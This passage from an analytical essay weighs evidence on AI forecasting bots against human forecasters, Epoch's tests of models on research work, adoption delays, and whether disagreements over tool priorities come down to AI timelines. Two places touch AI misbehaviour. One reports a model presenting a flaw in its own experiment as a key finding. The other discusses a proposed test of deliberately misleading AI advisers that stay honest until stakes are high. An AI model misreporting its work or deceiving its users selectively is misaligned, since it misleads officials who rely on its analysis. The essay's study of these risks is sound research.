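| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros over the first four seasons, and then nearly caught up. According to Metaculus, the spring comparison used 99 questions on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All resolved between January and May, so nobody had to forecast more than a few months ahead. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

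A gap near zero doesn't prove the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. For summer, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Measuring the gap to within one point would take about 1,300 questions, judging by how much the spring scores varied from question to question.

An adviser would also do worse with one bot than with several. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A ministry should therefore probably combine answers from a few of the best systems.

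A second test, ForecastBench, produced a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, about four months later than this result.

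This test has a weakness that the Metaculus one avoids, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for this autumn.

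A second objection concerns the market questions, where ForecastBench shows each forecaster the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, though the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. An adviser can look up a market price for free, so AI forecasts are most valuable on questions that no market covers. Scores on market questions are weaker evidence of how well AI forecasts those other questions.

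Some earlier claims of parity relied on events that had already happened, so a system could come across the answer while searching for evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such analyses, concluded that none was rigorous enough to rule out such leaks or statistical noise. The two Metaculus comparisons in 2026 are stronger evidence because the bots had to answer before the events happened.

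Some sceptics of AI forecasting have changed their minds. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he now considers the two close and notes that AI held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition in August. He has been working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but the competition results are public.

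### From a probability to a sound analysis

Besides a probability, a minister needs somebody to choose the right question, notice which evidence matters and realise when an analysis has gone wrong. Epoch AI tested similar skills in October by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

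In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye count that as failing because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

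Mistaking a flaw in its own method for a real finding would be especially dangerous in a tool for officials. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Similarly, a tool for analysing public information could search the wrong dates, find no reports of a new chip factory, and tell a minister that a rival country had stopped building.

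A second round in November had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about using AI to judge which analysis a minister should see.

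Automated analysis of public information had one encouraging result. Two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre, a task similar to estimating how much computing power a rival is building.

Epoch set only a few tasks, all from one organisation, so its percentages are a rough guide to how models would do in a ministry. They suggest that officials can already use AI to draft an analysis but still need someone competent to check it. A ministry has to find or train that person, which adds to the payoff delay.

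### Why short-range accuracy may not carry over

Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for a question that resolves in three months, but it could be badly wrong for one about what governments will do during a fast takeoff.

A short-range test may also miss an error that would matter greatly over a longer period. Suppose an export agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each month, but a forecaster believes the chance is 1%. The forecaster would put the chance of collapse within three months at 3% when it is really 6%, and within five years at 45% when it is really 70%.

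On Metaculus's scale, this error would lower the forecaster's score by an average of about 1.2 points on each three-month question and 12.7 points on each five-year one. The spring comparison had a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 points, so it could easily have missed this error in a forecaster who always made it, even though a minister using those forecasts to plan for 2031 would get very bad advice.

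Ministers also ask what would happen if they acted, and answering them requires a conditional forecast. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that they expect AI to get better at conditional forecasting gradually, with no sudden improvement when it understands the concept. In November they still considered AI worse at this than top superforecasters, and they expected a better measurement within a few months.

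Testing whether an AI system understands causes is harder still, because nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This should show how much less accurate an AI system is on causal forecasts than on ordinary ones. But the results may not apply to a government facing its first AI crisis, because the game has fixed rules and the government might change the rules as it goes.

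AI advisers might also deceive people deliberately. In Forethought's 2024 essay, Finnveden suggests a test in which one team makes AI advisers as subtly misleading as it can on questions one to twelve months ahead, and researchers check whether the people being advised notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that an AI system with its own aims could mislead people about more distant events too. Finnveden thinks such a system could probably also mislead them about near-term events in rare, high-stakes situations. A good record on thousands of ordinary questions wouldn't rule this out, because the system might answer honestly until the stakes were high enough.

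### How quickly people take up new tools

Building a first version no longer takes long. In spring, 111 bots from outside Metaculus competed for a $50,000 prize pool. The developer of the bot that came 11th has published its code, so a new team could start from a system that beat more than 90% of its competitors. A team could also do useful work in a 12-week programme like the fellowship on AI for human reasoning that the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit, ran in 2025. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit credits that fellowship with supporting many projects in the field.

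Twelve weeks is enough time to build a prototype but not to learn whether anyone will still be using it a year later. Stuhlmüller suggests that helping people adopt the tools may be the most important contribution anyone can make. Users can lag behind what a company is building. Elicit wants to help people make decisions, and by October 2025 it was working on a version that could estimate what would happen if California tried to secede. Most of its customers were then still using it for more traditional questions about medical research.

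Context notes on X have moved faster. Stuhlmüller reported in October 2025 that X's users had accepted an AI-written note for the first time. AI writers have also outperformed human ones in at least one analysis, so a shortage of human writers need not hold the system back for much longer.

Faster writing solves only part of the problem, because X still waits for people to rate each note. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a volunteer takes six hours to write a note, raters take another eight to approve it, and half of a post's remaining views happen every five hours. The note would then appear in time for only 14% of the views. If AI wrote it immediately, that share would rise to 33%, but two-thirds of the views would still come too early. Forethought also wants AI to predict the ratings, which would shorten the remaining delay.

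X users readily took to asking Grok to check facts, which is also evidence that public habits can change within months. Grok had the advantage of being inside an app that people already used. It spread even though most of its answers cited no source, so people can adopt a tool quickly without good evidence that it deserves their trust. An independent fact-checker with better evidence might spread much more slowly if it isn't part of a popular app.

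### Why institutions may take longer

Governments may not adopt a forecasting method just because it is accurate. Superforecasters became known through a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. A decade later, by Mantic's account, major institutions were still not using their methods for strategy. This is only one case, and Mantic had a commercial reason to describe the market as untouched, but it suggests that good evidence can exist for ten years without changing how institutions make decisions.

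Finnveden's explanation was that good forecasting habits don't help enough to force slow-changing professions to adopt them. He meant putting probabilities on questions that matter to one's decisions, checking how those forecasts turn out, and tracking how often one's advisers are right. An AI system can supply the probabilities in minutes, but officials would still have to change how they work to learn from past forecasts or judge their advisers by results.

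AI is much cheaper and quicker than a team of superforecasters, which gives organisations a stronger incentive to switch. So far, that incentive applies mainly to estimating probabilities on ordinary questions. Epoch's results suggest that AI can't yet do the rest of an analyst's job, so a ministry can't simply replace a slow-moving team with a better AI team.

An organisation can adopt AI quickly once the AI is good enough for a task. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. But Epoch is a research group that studies AI, and its staff could judge the charts at a glance. A ministry would have to approve the software, protect its secrets and decide who is responsible when a forecast is wrong.

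Individual officials can act sooner than their ministries. An adviser who buys a forecast without waiting for official approval may influence one decision, but the practice depends on that adviser and could end when they change jobs. Such a forecast also leaves out any secret information that would have changed it.

Finnveden recommends that forecasting services start working with important institutions as soon as the services work well, or even before. Suppose a team needs three months to develop a service, nine months to build a track record and eighteen months to get through a ministry's approval and training. If it starts in December 2026 and does these one after another, officials can start using the service in June 2029. If the ministry begins its approval as soon as the service is developed, while the team is still building its track record, officials can start nine months earlier,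 in September 2028.

The ministry risks approving a service that later turns out to be poor. A trial could limit the damage if officials recorded the forecasts without acting on them until the results came in. They would also learn how well the service forecasts on their own questions, which they can't learn from a public competition.

### What could fit into two, five or ten years

Better AI shortens some stages much more than others. The times below are rough estimates for a team that starts now. The estimates for institutions and most public habits are inferences from very little evidence.

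| Stage | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building a prototype | Weeks to a year | Experience with forecasting bots and a 12-week fellowship |
| Earning a track record | Under a year for short-range forecasts; about five years for a commentator's reliability | Metaculus's tournaments; the number of predictions a commentator makes |
| Entering an institution | One to five years, and perhaps more than ten | Inference, with human forecasting as a warning |
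| Changing public habits | Months inside a popular app; five to ten years elsewhere | Grok's use on X; otherwise inference |

Even the quickest kind of track record takes months to build. Metaculus's spring tournament began on 7 January, and Wilson (2026) published the comparison with the Pros, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on 2 September, almost eight months later. By then, some developers had probably moved to newer models. A ministry that wants evidence about the exact version it is buying will always be somewhat behind the latest models.

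Within two years, a team could plausibly get a few advisers or an eager ministry to use a forecasting service regularly. AI-written context notes could become common on a platform whose owner wants them, and public tests of AI models could change how companies train those models. All of these use existing technology and need only a few people to cooperate. A service that most of a government relied on would probably take at least five years.

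Even two years could be too long for the argument that favours quick tools. The worked example comparing a forecasting assistant with a public reliability system assumed that the assistant would be in use within one year. If it took 21 months, as in the overlapping schedule above, officials could use it for only about four months before 2029, instead of 13. If its benefit before 2029 shrank in proportion, its total score with leverage would fall from 5.5 to about 2.5, well below the public system's 5.1. Someone who wants to influence decisions before 2029 would therefore do better to find officials who could use an existing service now than to build a new one.

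Five years is a more realistic horizon for tools that plan scenarios or automate the analysis of public information. Developers can build prototypes today, but they need time to learn when the results are sound. Forethought proposes first building a track record in areas where outcomes eventually become clear, such as how companies behave around their earnings reports. It also notes that some tools may need to be quite good before there is much demand for them, which is a reason to work on their components and track record in the meantime.

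A reliability tracker could rate some politicians and commentators fairly within five years, or sooner if AI scored their old statements. Changing what they say would probably take closer to ten years, because they would have to expect voters to look at the ratings and care about them. A deal with a popular platform could bring the tracker an audience sooner, but it would then depend on the platform's owner, who might drop it for giving a friend or an advertiser a bad rating.

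Ten years may not be enough to produce a philosophical assistant that people have good reason to trust. Developers can build a version today, and the public might adopt it as quickly as X's users adopted Grok. But without an agreed way to tell good philosophical advice from bad, ten years of use would show only that people liked its answers.

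## Whether disagreements about priorities come down to forecasts

Two people who accept all of these estimates of how long tools take to build and spread could still disagree about which tool to build first. A common explanation is that they expect transformative AI at different times. If that were usually the reason, funders could settle most of these disagreements by agreeing on a forecast.

There are two ways to check. People with similar forecasts should rank tools similarly, and people whose forecasts change should change their rankings.

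Here, "forecast" means only a prediction about when AI will reach some level and how fast it will improve after that. Whether a company will build a fact-checker anyway and whether a dictator will misuse one are also questions about the future. But if all such questions counted as forecasts, almost any disagreement about plans could be explained as a disagreement about forecasts, which would not help a funder.

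### 30% or a few hundred people

Forethought's figure of perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk seems far more ambitious than the few hundred people 80,000 Hours wanted. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought the share could easily rise above half once AI applications were a big deal.

The two figures cover different work. Forethought's 30% includes epistemic tools, coordination tools such as automated negotiators, and tools for particular risks, such as automated AI safety research and monitoring for pandemic pathogens. 80,000 Hours counts only the epistemic and coordination tools, and discusses some of the risk-specific tools under separate problems.

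This could account for much of the gap. Suppose 2,000 people work on existential risk. Forethought's 30% share is 600 people, and if half of them worked on tools for particular risks, 300 would be left for epistemic and coordination tools. If the field had 10,000 people, 1,500 would be left. Vaintrob has called the 30% "just a loose number", so the comparison can't be exact.

Still, 80,000 Hours thinks there is a real difference between its view and that of Forethought's researchers, whom it describes as more optimistic about having many more people work in this area. It admits that it may be underrating the work. Besides its doubts about usefulness and harm, it points out that the field is immature and has few jobs, so the work suits people who can start something themselves. Vaintrob is more confident that the area can absorb newcomers, because they can build different tools in parallel,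 whereas in policy advocacy they might compete for the same few opportunities.

These stated reasons concern how many people can be useful and how much harm they might do. 80,000 Hours doesn't say that it expects AI later than Forethought does, and it argues against waiting for AI companies to build the tools because AGI might come first. Neither organisation gave a probability distribution with its recommendation, so their forecasts could still have differed somewhat.

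Timelines might also affect whether it makes sense to test the field with a small group first, though neither mentions this. 80,000 Hours hopes that the first few hundred people will find out whether the field is promising, so that others can follow. A two-year trial starting now would take a tenth of the time before the end of 2046, but nearly all of the time before 2029. Someone who shared 80,000 Hours' doubts but had a very short timeline might therefore want more people to start immediately, or might give up on the field.

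### Whether companies will build the tools anyway

In a comment on Forethought's paper, Delaney said the right share was closer to 5% than 30%. Delaney expected epistemic and coordination tools to "mostly be built by default" because politicians would pay to know which policies will be popular, academics would like to know which findings will hold up, and companies could use automated negotiators in mergers.

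Delaney would focus instead on automating research into AI safety, governance and strategy. Companies have less incentive to do this, and people already in the field have the notes, drafts and judgement that an AI system would need to learn from.

One of the paper's authors replied that companies would eventually build epistemic tools, but that the aim was to have them sooner, and that the most profitable tools might not be the most useful. The author added that the same objection could apply to safety research, because whichever company was winning the race would obviously want its AI to be safe. Delaney seemed to agree, but didn't say whether the 5% had changed.

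Nobody in this exchange based their argument on when advanced AI will arrive. Delaney advises people to plan for timelines somewhat earlier than their median, so a belief that advanced AI is far away probably doesn't explain the 5%. The stated disagreement is about what the market will provide and what people in the field do best.

The 5% is odd because Delaney's own priority, automating safety research, counts towards Forethought's 30%. The likely explanation is that Delaney thinks this automation needs little preparation. Most organisations keep their old documents anyway, and could hand them over once AI is ready to learn from them. Forethought's paper recommends more preparation, including collecting examples of good work and reorganising tasks so that AI can take them over.

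People who agree about what the market will build can still disagree about how much the market objection matters, because they expect the important decisions at different times. Suppose a charity could release a fact-checker in mid-2028 and a company would release an equally good one in mid-2029. If the important decisions are spread evenly over the 20 years after mid-2028, 5% of them fall in the year when only the charity's tool is available. If they are spread over two years instead, half of them do.

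The market's role also varies by tool. Delaney's prediction has held up well for general forecasting but looks weaker for philosophical assistants. 80,000 Hours similarly expects traders to pay for forecasts but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools for reasoning about ethics. A funder can check who sells which tools without first settling on an AI timeline.

### Raising the floor or the ceiling

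In Elicit's post, Stuhlmüller divides projects into those that raise the floor and those that raise the ceiling. Raising the floor means helping everyone reason better, for example by showing a reliability rating beside each person on a social network. Raising the ceiling means reaching a better understanding than any human has now. His most ambitious example is a scenario planner that searches an enormous tree of possible events and responses, as the program AlphaGo did with moves in the board game Go.

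Stuhlmüller is excited about both, and presents both in the context of a takeoff lasting perhaps 6–12 months. So the same forecast can be compatible with interest in very different tools. But he was describing a field to people who might join any part of it, and didn't have to divide a budget. If he could have funded only one project, his forecast might have led him to favour one side.

The choice between floor and ceiling probably depends more on who will make the important decisions. Someone who expects a few company heads to make them has reason to give those people the best possible scenario planner, while someone who expects legislatures to decide under pressure from voters has more reason to improve what voters know. This follows from what the two kinds of tool do, though Stuhlmüller doesn't make the argument.

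Takeoff speed matters because it affects who gets to decide. A takeoff lasting a few months might be over before the next election, while one lasting a decade would give voters several chances to change the government. But two people who both expect a six-month takeoff could still disagree about who would be in charge. One might expect the government to take over the leading AI company within weeks, and the other might expect the company's head to keep control throughout.

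Short timelines can also favour work on the floor. Stuhlmüller counts public tests of AI models' honesty as work on the floor, and AI companies could respond to those within months. A scenario planner that outperforms every human expert might take much longer to build.

Forecasts seem to have a clearer effect on how people would work on a tool. Stuhlmüller emphasizes adoption partly because of the possibility that transformative AI is close. Vaintrob says the choice of method depends on the period someone is aiming at, because some methods take a long time to produce results and others assume that AI development will keep working much as it does now. So if two people both chose to fund a fact-checker, the one with shorter timelines might spend the money on getting an existing version into newsrooms, and the other on better training data.

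### Do people change priorities when their forecasts change?

The clearest candidate for a disagreement that comes down to forecasts is the one over 80,000 Hours' decision to focus its whole strategy on AGI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people might disagree with the shift because they had different AI timelines, but also because they saw less risk in advanced AI or valued its earlier strategy more highly. A commenter called untanglerfish attributed the change to short timelines and asked 80,000 Hours to commit to reversing it if those timelines proved wrong. For example, it could promise to broaden its focus again if AI models had not passed a specified test by 2030.

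AI timelines seem to have influenced this decision. But 80,000 Hours was choosing between AI and other problems, a much larger choice than one between a forecasting service and a reliability tracker. A forecast could easily settle that larger choice without settling which tool to build first.

Vaintrob's reasoning is an example closer to epistemic tools. In the podcast interview, Vaintrob recalled once being more worried that AI would keep improving for a while without changing the world much. Vaintrob had since seen significant effects, and said that a plateau in AI progress or very slow adoption would be a reason to direct fewer people to AI applications. This fits the idea that priorities depend on forecasts, but the forecast was about how soon AI would affect the world, and the priority was how many people should work on applications of every kind rather than which epistemic tools to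 build first.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had a larger surprise. Todd told Qureshi (2026) in May that some of the people with the best records of forecasting AI had put a 10% chance on AI research being automated that year. Todd, who hadn't seriously considered that an intelligence explosion could start so soon, was "pretty shocked". Even so, the interview covers three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Like Delaney, Todd thinks people at different career stages should plan differently, so a new graduate needn't bet on AGI by 2029.

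People also change their priorities without changing their forecasts. In Forethought's April 2026 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say they already knew that rapid AI progress could transform many fields, but hadn't worked out what this meant for epistemic tools. Once they had, they kept the same view of how AI would develop but shifted their emphasis from building tools to preparing for automated development, and recommended different preparations for different tools. Similarly, Levin reversed the advice about taking a master's degree by adding leverage to the calculation, without changing the dates.

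Forethought argues that the order of events can matter as well as their dates. Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2035 might therefore build different tools if only one of them expects AI to transform public debate before then.

### When the forecast follows the project

People might also adopt a forecast because it supports the tool they already favour. The founder of a forecasting start-up has a reason to believe that the important decisions are close, since donors will otherwise ask why they shouldn't wait for better models, while the founder of a reliability tracker has a reason to believe that there is still time to build an audience. Without being dishonest, either could be slower to question evidence that suits them, or could quote a forecast for whichever milestone makes their project look well timed.

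*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, comes closest to measuring how forecasts relate to deeper disagreements. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

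Both groups looked for the questions most likely to change their minds among those that would be answered by 2030. On average, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. This is the effect of a single question, so it may understate how much near-term events matter in total. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if one question could resolve most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

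Longer-range forecasts differed far more. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If only their forecasts of AI's abilities had been compared, the groups would have seemed to agree about timelines, because both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100.

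The sceptics also tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and gave less weight than the other group to theoretical arguments with many steps. Such habits could affect both forecasts and choices of tool. For example, someone who distrusts long arguments might expect transformative AI to come late and might also see little use in an assistant for philosophers. Their forecast would match their priorities without having caused them, so evidence that AI was coming sooner might not make them value the assistant more.

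For both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. This could be sensible, because a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence, but it could also mean that people partly believe what their friends believe. Rosenberg and colleagues raise motivated reasoning as a possible explanation for the lack of agreement, but their study doesn't establish it. The study was also about the size of a risk, so it is only indirect evidence about how people choose tools.

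The commitment that untanglerfish proposed would help donors tell whether a project depends on a forecast. Before starting, a team building a reliability tracker could write down its forecast and promise to reconsider the project if an AI company automated most of its research before 2028. If that happened and the team carried on for a new reason, the reason might be a good one, but donors would know that the original forecast mattered less than the team had thought.

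### How far the explanation holds

| Case | Reasons people gave | How dates or takeoff might matter (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or a few hundred people | Maturity of the field, how many people it can absorb, possible harm | A trial period costs more if AI comes soon |
| Delaney's 5% | What the market will provide, what people in the field do best | A head start matters more if decisions come soon |
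| Floor or ceiling | None, because Stuhlmüller wants both | A fast takeoff may leave fewer people in charge |
| 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI | Timelines, the level of risk, the value of its earlier strategy | Already a stated reason |

In the three cases about tools, nobody gave differing timelines as the main reason for differing priorities, so disagreements about priorities don't always come down to forecasts. People who all take short timelines seriously still disagree about markets, misuse, leverage and how many newcomers a field can use.

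These are only a few cases, though, and the people in them are closely connected. 80,000 Hours drew on Forethought's paper and thanked Vaintrob for input. Stuhlmüller thanked Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and Vaintrob for theirs. Forethought thanked Stuhlmüller, Ord and Greenblatt, among others, in its paper. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on that paper and ran the fellowship that Stuhlmüller praised.

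People who comment on one another's drafts probably have more similar forecasts than people chosen at random, so forecasts may explain little of the disagreement within this group but much more across a wider range of people. Similarly, age explains little of the difference in height among ten-year-olds but a great deal among children of all ages. Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on resilience fits their expectation of slow change, and Forethought's focus on speeding up particular tools fits its expectation of rapid change. But they also disagree about what kind of thing AI is, so their forecasts probably explain only part of the difference in their priorities.

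An experiment could separate these causes better than published essays can. Researchers could ask funders to divide $10 million between quick tools and slow ones, first using their own forecasts and then using one the researchers supplied. Suppose one funder initially gave 80% to quick tools and another gave 30%, but with the same forecast they gave 65% and 45%. The gap would have shrunk from 50 points to 20, so the difference in their forecasts would account for about 60% of the disagreement. The funders could then discuss what explains the other 40%.
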